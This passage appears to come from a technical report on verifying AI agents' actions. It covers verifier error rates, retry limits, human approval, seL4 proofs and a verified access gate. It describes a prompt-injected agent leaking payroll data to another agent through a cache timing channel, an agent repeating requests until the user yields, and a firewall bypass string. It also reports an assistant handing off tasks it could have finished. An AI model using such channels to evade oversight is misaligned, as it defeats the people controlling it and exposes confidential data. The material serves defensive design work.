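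The share of valid commands also affects how often a refusal is correct. Four out of five commands in the test set are invalid, so nearly every refusal there is correct. If only 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the verifier at the 7 per cent setting would catch 48 of them and refuse about 67 valid ones, so more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and otherwise warning the agent. This suits an agent that makes honest mistakes, as the paper assumes, but an agent under an attacker's influence could ignore the warning. A verifier could similarly allow or deny an action based on exact checks alone, such as the lookup in M's table of capabilities, and refer doubtful cases to a person when the possible harm is serious.

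Accepting a wrong action can be worse than refusing a good one, because nobody may notice the error. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to Python files. When edits specified their place by line number and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1 per cent changed the wrong lines without an error message. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match never silently changed the wrong lines. They failed visibly, so the agent could try again. A state version protects line-number edits in a similar way, because the verifier can refuse an edit based on an older version of the file.

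### Retry limits

An agent that can retry without limit may never stop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes separate checks for the whole task, the plan and the individual step. A rejection sends the agent back only to the level where the error arose. Each level allows a fixed number of rejections, after which the agent stops and reports which level failed.

For M, the levels could work as follows:

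| Level | Typical denial | What M redoes |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Malformed request | The same request, corrected |
| Plan | No authority, or an invariant broken | The choice of objects to delete |
| Task | No permitted plan reaches 120 GB | Nothing; it reports why it stopped |

The limits also cap how long a task can take. If M may make five plans, each with at most four steps and three attempts per step, it makes no more than 60 proposals. At 9.3 to 15.3 seconds per request, the range used in the earlier time budget, 60 proposals take about 9 to 15 minutes. The verifier should keep its own count for each agent, because a compromised runtime could ignore its limit.

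Afoud and Wu tested part of this design with a small, eight-billion-parameter model on five questions that each required several searches. The unverified agents answered none. They ran until they reached a step limit or, without one, until the model's provider cut them off. The verified version without a planner answered four of the five questions and declined the other. A second round on the same questions gave identical results, so its total of eight answers in ten runs is no stronger evidence than four in five.

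The pilot also does not isolate the effect of verification. The verified agents had other protections, including a rule against repeating an identical action, which may have been enough to stop the endless loops. Fixed checks produced eight of the nine corrections observed across all 47 runs, and a language-model judge produced the other.

A retry limit is also necessary because some objections are impossible to satisfy. The judge rejected all five plans it received, usually because a plan did not guarantee that a later search would return the right person. No plan can guarantee that, so revising the plan could not meet this objection.

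*Soteria*'s planning tests suggest that retries help when the errors are mostly in syntax, which a model can correct from an error message. This was the case with a library of verified sub-plans, where 48.5 per cent of plans passed at the first attempt and 95.6 per cent within the retry limit. Without the library, only 63 per cent passed within the limit, because many plans broke a policy rule and needed a new design.

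M's runtime can avoid some retries. A denial of snap-18 at state version 8 and policy version 3 remains correct until one of those numbers changes. The runtime can store the denial with both numbers and return it if M repeats the proposal. If the backup service creates a new payroll backup, the state version goes up and M may submit the proposal again.

Denials for stale state should have a separate limit, because other agents usually cause them. If they counted toward the same limit as other denials, M could run out of attempts just because a volume was busy.

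### Asking a person

When no permitted action reaches the goal, or a check cannot settle a case, a person has to decide. Agents do not always ask at the right time. In *Soteria*'s shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, and it handed 23 tasks to a person. In one of these, it gathered everything it needed for an exchange in eleven lookups and then gave up. With a verified plan, it made the change every time.

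If the verifier asks for approval too often, it causes approval fatigue, in which people start to approve requests without reading them. If an agent ran 200 valid commands a day and the verifier wrongly questioned 7 per cent of them, its user would receive 14 unnecessary requests a day, and a user with ten such agents would receive 140. Users could easily miss the few requests that matter, so an inaccurate verifier may protect very little even when a person reviews the commands it questions.

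The verifier should generate the text of the request and state the exact action and its effect, such as "Delete snap-18. Payroll will have no backup." M's explanation is less reliable, because the note planted in the cache could have shaped it. If the interface displays that explanation, it should label it as the agent's text.

A refusal should also last. In Kaer, once the user refuses to authorize a capability, the planner cannot request it again in response to the same failure. Without this rule, an agent could repeat its request until the user gave in.

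A person's approval should cover one request and should not replace the other checks. The state may change while the person is deciding, and M's request expires after 30 seconds, so M's runtime has to prepare a new request after the approval and the verifier has to check it again.

The user's approval should not override the payroll rule either, since the user who wants more free space may not be responsible for payroll's data. If the person who is responsible accepts having no backup, they can change the rule, which raises the policy version and records the decision.

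### Plans that stop halfway

If M had not been allowed to delete the cache, it would have stopped at 100 GB with snap-17 already gone. The company would have lost a backup, and the user would still not have enough space.

Checking the whole plan before the first action reduces this risk. If the verifier had checked M's planned deletions together at version 7, as it does for a batch, M could have chosen snap-17 and the cache from the start. It is also better to delete the cache, which the system can rebuild, before the snapshot, so that both backups still exist if something goes wrong after the first step.

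A plan can still fail because a disk breaks or another agent changes the state, and being able to undo the completed steps is then useful. GoEX, a runtime that Patil and colleagues described in 2024, let a person judge an action after seeing its result. It combined an undo function with limits on the damage an action could do. Judging a result is often easier than judging a proposal, but this approach works only if the action is reversible or the possible damage is small.

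Undo conflicts with M's goal because, to restore snap-17 later, the storage service would have to keep the 40 GB of data that M is meant to free. The service could copy the snapshot to another volume first, but this would take time and use space there.

If an action cannot be undone, a compensating action may make up for part of its effect. A company can refund a wrong payment or send a correction after a wrong e-mail, although the recipient has already read the first one. After losing snap-17, payroll could make a new backup, but it would not contain files that existed only in the old one.

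A compensating action is also a proposal, so the verifier can refuse it. In the example, M has the right to delete snapshots but not to create them. If a plan depends on compensation, the user should grant the necessary right before the plan starts. The plan also has to reserve the resources, since a new 40 GB backup would use up much of the space M had gained.

When neither undo nor compensation works, M has to hand over an unfinished task. Afoud and Wu propose a ledger of accepted steps to preserve completed work in such cases, but they have not yet built it. In the storage example, the storage service's log can serve the same purpose.

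## What has been formally proved and what the proofs assume

All the checks described so far are programs, so a bug in the kernel or the verifier could let a forbidden action through. Testing can find such bugs, but a formal proof can rule out whole classes of them if its assumptions hold.

### Refinement

The central proof about seL4 compares two descriptions of the kernel, an abstract specification and the C code. The specification describes what each system call should do. When M calls the verifier, the kernel should deliver the message and the badge if M's slot holds an endpoint capability with the right to send and a receiver is waiting. The C code implements this behavior with pointers, lists and packed bits.

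A refinement proof shows that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. It uses a relation R that matches states of the C program with states of the specification, and establishes for every system call:

```
if R(c, a) holds and the code goes from state c to state c',
then the specification allows a step from a to some a' for which R(c', a') holds
```

If the code and the specification match when the kernel starts, they match after any number of calls, by the same kind of induction as for the payroll invariant. Readers can then learn how the kernel behaves from the specification alone.

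The program Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the proof. Its users write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved yet, and the researchers removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verifying 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which helps explain why such proofs exist for a microkernel and not for Linux.

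### What the kernel proofs establish

The refinement proof establishes functional correctness, which means the code follows its specification. This rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and similar faults. But the specification itself could be flawed, so the researchers also proved three properties of it, which carry over to the code.

Integrity means that no component can change data without write access to it. This prevents M from changing the private memory of the verifier and the storage service, whatever code M runs.

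Confidentiality means a program cannot learn information without authorization. The guarantee holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. If M and R were in the same domain, the theorem would not cover leaks between them.

Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, the kernel achieves this by allocating none for itself after startup. A program that needs a new kernel object must supply the memory for it, so M cannot exhaust the memory the verifier depends on.

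Not every version of seL4 has all these proofs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and *Frequently Asked Questions* with the 2026 announcements.

| Processor architecture | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code follows the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | No |
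| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Where the last column says "No", the compiler remains part of the trusted computing base.

Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, completed the kernel's security proofs for AArch64 by proving confidentiality. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains one difficulty in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The physical registers that hold the state of a virtual machine's processor and of the floating-point unit can keep their contents when the kernel switches programs. The proof has to show that the next program cannot get any information from them.

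With the new proof, AArch64 is the only architecture in the table with security proofs for a configuration that can run virtual machines. It is therefore the natural choice when an agent needs Linux and its Linux system must be kept apart from the verifier.

Another proof from 2026 covers the functional correctness of the mixed-criticality configuration, MCS, on RISC-V. MCS provides the time accounting that keeps an agent from using up others' processor time by flooding the verifier with requests. The corresponding proof for AArch64 is unfinished. The security proofs do not yet cover MCS, so a designer cannot have both this protection and the full security proofs in the same kernel.

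### Assumptions about the machine

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel proofs depend on the following:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a correct starting state.
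- No device overwrites memory that it should leave alone.

People also had to identify the conditions under which virtual memory does not interfere with the kernel's execution. Isabelle checks that the kernel meets these conditions, but not that the list of conditions is complete.

The assumption about devices affects the storage example most, because a faulty or hostile disk driver could direct its device's memory transfers at kernel memory. An IOMMU can block such transfers, but none of the verified configurations covers its use. The designer must therefore either trust the drivers or use kernel features outside the proofs. Without an IOMMU, the network driver is also part of the trusted computing base, although M needs it only to reach the model.

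The system's configuration must also meet the theorems' conditions. If a setup mistake gives M write access to the verifier's memory, the kernel will allow M to write there, as its specification requires. On one ARMv7 configuration, a verified program can create the initial capabilities from a written description.

All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core. seL4 also runs on several cores, but that version is unverified. Researchers are working on a proof for a design that runs a separate kernel on each core.

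The known defects fit these boundaries. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and over a decade of use. Unverified code has had several:

- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error in a multicore Arm configuration with virtual machines.
- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had affected virtual machines on x86 since version 4.0.0.
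- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm.

For seL4 version 17.0.0, from 2026, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, which does not include time. Suppose two agents, R and M, run in separate domains and share no capabilities. R may read confidential payroll files but has no network connection, while M can reach its model provider. The proof does not rule out R leaking payroll data to M through timing.

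If R and M run on the same processor, they share its caches. R can send a 1 by reading enough of its own memory to push M's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. M recovers the bits by measuring how long its own reads take, then sends them to an attacker through its connection. Neither agent has accessed anything without permission. An agent under prompt injection could do this if it can run scripts.

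*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the remedy, which is time protection. The kernel gives each domain its own part of a cache where the hardware allows this. It clears any remaining shared state when it switches domains, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the switch leaks no information.

Time protection is difficult to enforce on ordinary processors. Tests on x86 and Arm found no instruction for clearing many of the small caches and buffers inside a core. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and ETH Zürich have built the missing functions into Cheshire, an open RISC-V design. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware is still in progress, so agents that must keep secrets from one another would be safer on separate machines.

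### From a correct kernel to a correct verifier

A verifier on seL4 makes a system call to wait for the next proposal. Proving the verifier correct would require a precise statement of what may have changed when that call returns. Sison points out that the kernel proofs do not yet provide one. The specification describes how the kernel behaves, but nobody has finished proving that it matches the reference manual's description of each call.

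Calls that wait for another program are especially hard to verify, because the kernel may handle any number of unrelated events while they wait. An earlier proof about the Microkit's message loop assumed that these calls behave as expected. Sison reports that proofs for some of them are almost complete.

### Turning a policy into a data format

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, verified a smaller component, a gate that accepts or refuses web requests. They wanted to prevent errors like one in the firewall OPNsense. Its written policy was correct, but the code that enforced it only checked whether a permitted string appeared somewhere in the web address, so an attacker could add `?api/core/menu` to a forbidden address and get through.

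The gate treats permission as a question of format. It puts the policy, the request and the facts about the sender into one 75-byte record, which is valid only if the request is authorized. The gate can then reject an unauthorized request as invalid, just as a program that reads dates may reject a month of 13.

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 4 | The sender's role, number of recent requests and permission bits |
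| 64 | Eight rules of 8 bytes each |
| 5 | The requested object and operation |
| 2 | Placeholders to which the format attaches its two conditions |

Rule i specifies an object pᵢ, a set of operations mᵢ, a minimum role ρᵢ and required permission bits σᵢ. For a request with object p and operation m, from a sender with role α, permission bits σ and c recent requests, the conditions are:

```
match(i) = (p = pᵢ) ∧ (m ⊆ mᵢ) ∧ (α ≥ ρᵢ) ∧ (σᵢ ⊆ σ)
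accept   = (c < N) ∧ (match(1) ∨ match(2) ∨ ... ∨ match(8))
```

N limits the number of requests and is 50 per minute in the demonstration. Refused requests count too.

In the storage example, three rules in the same format would let M delete snap-17, snap-18 and the cache. A request to delete the audit log would match none of them, so its record would be invalid. Unused slots contain a reserved number that never matches an object, so a missing rule leads to a refusal.

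EverParse, a generator of verified parsers, turns a 245-line description of the format into C code. The main theorem holds for every policy π, request q and session s (the facts about the sender):

```
validator(encode(π, q, s)) = true   if and only if   accept(π, q, s)
```

The proof rules out both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Software checked the harder part, which is that the C code accepts a record exactly when the format's conditions hold, whatever bytes the record contains. Iammongkol and colleagues proved on paper that those conditions, applied to an encoded request, are the same as the policy's.

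An administrator can change the rules without a new proof because they are data inside the record. Adding new web addresses requires running the tools again, and adding a new kind of condition requires a new proof. The payroll rule would need a new proof because the record has no field for the number of remaining backups. The language also has no wildcards, so an administrator cannot write one rule for "all snapshots".

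### The nine assumptions behind the gate

The theorem depends on the first six assumptions below. The other three concern seL4, which must ensure that every request reaches the gate and that no other program corrupts the record.

| Assumption | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The reserved number never identifies a real object | Proved for the program that reads the web request |
| The code that copies values into the record puts them in the right places | Inspection and tests |
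| EverParse and its proof tools work correctly | Review and use in other projects |
| The C compiler works correctly | Trust in the compiler |
| The processor stores numbers in the expected byte order | True of the x86 target |
| Each permission bit has an independent meaning | The policy's author has to ensure it |
| seL4's specification expresses the intended protection | Judgement, since no proof can settle it |
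| The hardware isolates programs correctly | Trust in the hardware |
| seL4's boot code, drivers and other unverified parts work correctly | Trust, since the demonstration does not use the fully verified configuration |

The copying code is the weakest point in the gate itself. If it put snap-18's number where snap-17's belongs, the validator would make a correct decision about the wrong object. The code is short and has no branches, so a reviewer can compare it with the format line by line.

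The demonstration targets x86, for which seL4 has no proofs of integrity or confidentiality. The login component, which assigns each user's role and permission bits, is also unverified. The kernel's isolation can stop the login component from corrupting the gate's memory, but not from giving an ordinary user the administrator role.

Iammongkol and colleagues ran 391 tests, and all of them passed. Of these, 211 covered the method, 119 the program that reads web requests, 46 the gate's processing steps and 8 the request counter. Only 7 tested the complete system, and those ran in an emulator. The tests are useful mainly for the parts that have no proof.

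The validator's worst-case time was 17 nanoseconds with eight rules and 992 nanoseconds with 512 rules, which are enough to cover all 420 web addresses in OPNsense's access policy. The longer time is about 0.001 milliseconds, compared with the 0.44 milliseconds for policy evaluation in the earlier time budget. Neither time includes reading the web request or passing messages between components.

Checking the proof takes longer, and memory limits how many rules can be verified together. The tools verified eight rules in 19 seconds but ran out of memory at 32. For OPNsense, the researchers split the rules into 64 groups of eight, which took almost 17 minutes to verify. A small unverified program combines the groups' answers. The complete system on seL4 used only eight rules.

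### The layers on top of one another

In the storage example, a correct outcome depends on five layers.

| Layer | Does a proof exist? | What it says | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Yes, for certain seL4 configurations | The code follows its specification, which enforces isolation | Hardware, boot code, devices, setup and timing |
| Checker | For the small gate, but not for a complete verifier | It accepts a request exactly when the policy does | Copying code, compiler and the sender's recorded rights |
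| Policy | For some policies, such as Tether's | No sequence of allowed actions breaks the stated invariants | Whether the invariants include everything important |
| Model of the state | No | Nothing | Whether the record matches the disk |
| User's intention | No | Nothing | Whether the request and the policy express what people want |

*Soteria* proves that an agent's plan follows the written policy, but not that the plan does what the user intended. Heiser explains that the last row must always include some trust because people's expectations are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification includes all of them.

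The layers are also less connected than they appear in the table, because none of these projects has proved a single theorem that covers everything from the kernel to the policy. Tether runs on Linux, so its policy proofs cannot rely on seL4's. The gate runs on seL4, but in a configuration without the full set of proofs.

### A wrong deletion with every proof intact

Suppose all the missing proofs existed for the storage example. The kernel and the complete verifier are correct, the record matches the disk, and somebody has proved that payroll always keeps at least one backup. After making snap-17, payroll removed last year's wage records from its live files. Snap-17 now contains the only copy, which the law requires the company to keep. The payroll manager knows this, but nobody wrote a rule about it.

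M sensibly starts by deleting the cache, which raises the free space from 60 GB to 85 GB and the state version from 7 to 8. It then proposes deleting snap-17, and the kernel delivers the proposal with the correct badge. The verifier determines that M has authority for the deletion and that snap-18 would remain, so the invariant holds. It issues a permit, and the storage service deletes exactly the snapshot named in the request.

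The volume now has 125 GB free and M has reached its goal, but the wage records are gone. This happened without an attacker or a malfunctioning component, and every theorem is still true.

The policy lacked a rule that snap-17 must exist until the retention period ends. With that rule, the same verifier would have denied the proposal. A proof cannot show that the rule is missing, because it only compares the system with written conditions. The seL4 Foundation says that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

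### Correct parts and correct systems

Evidence for the value of proofs also comes from outside seL4. The seL4 Foundation cites a study in which researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They used about six years of processor time testing the verified compiler CompCert and found no case of wrongly translated code, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Proofs also make attacks harder without requiring anyone to guess the attacker's method. The OPNsense trick, for example, fails against the gate because adding anything to an address makes it a different address.

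At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan, a former Assistant National Cyber Director at the White House, argued in a keynote that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". Each component can behave exactly as proved while the system remains unpredictable. The seL4 Foundation's abstract of her talk contains no measurements, but the loss of snap-17 is an example of what she describes. She wants to extend verification to whole systems under normal, abnormal and hostile conditions, with reasoning that the teams responsible can follow.

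Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, gave the other keynote and was less concerned with completeness. He argued that security is a matter of economics, and that a system is secure enough when attacking it costs so much that attackers go elsewhere. On this view, wider use of the existing proofs matters more than stronger proofs.

That argument works better for attacks than for omissions in the policy. A verified kernel makes it harder for an attacker to reach the snapshots without a permit, but M deleted the wage records without any attack. To prevent that loss, someone who knew about the records would have had to review the policy before M started work.
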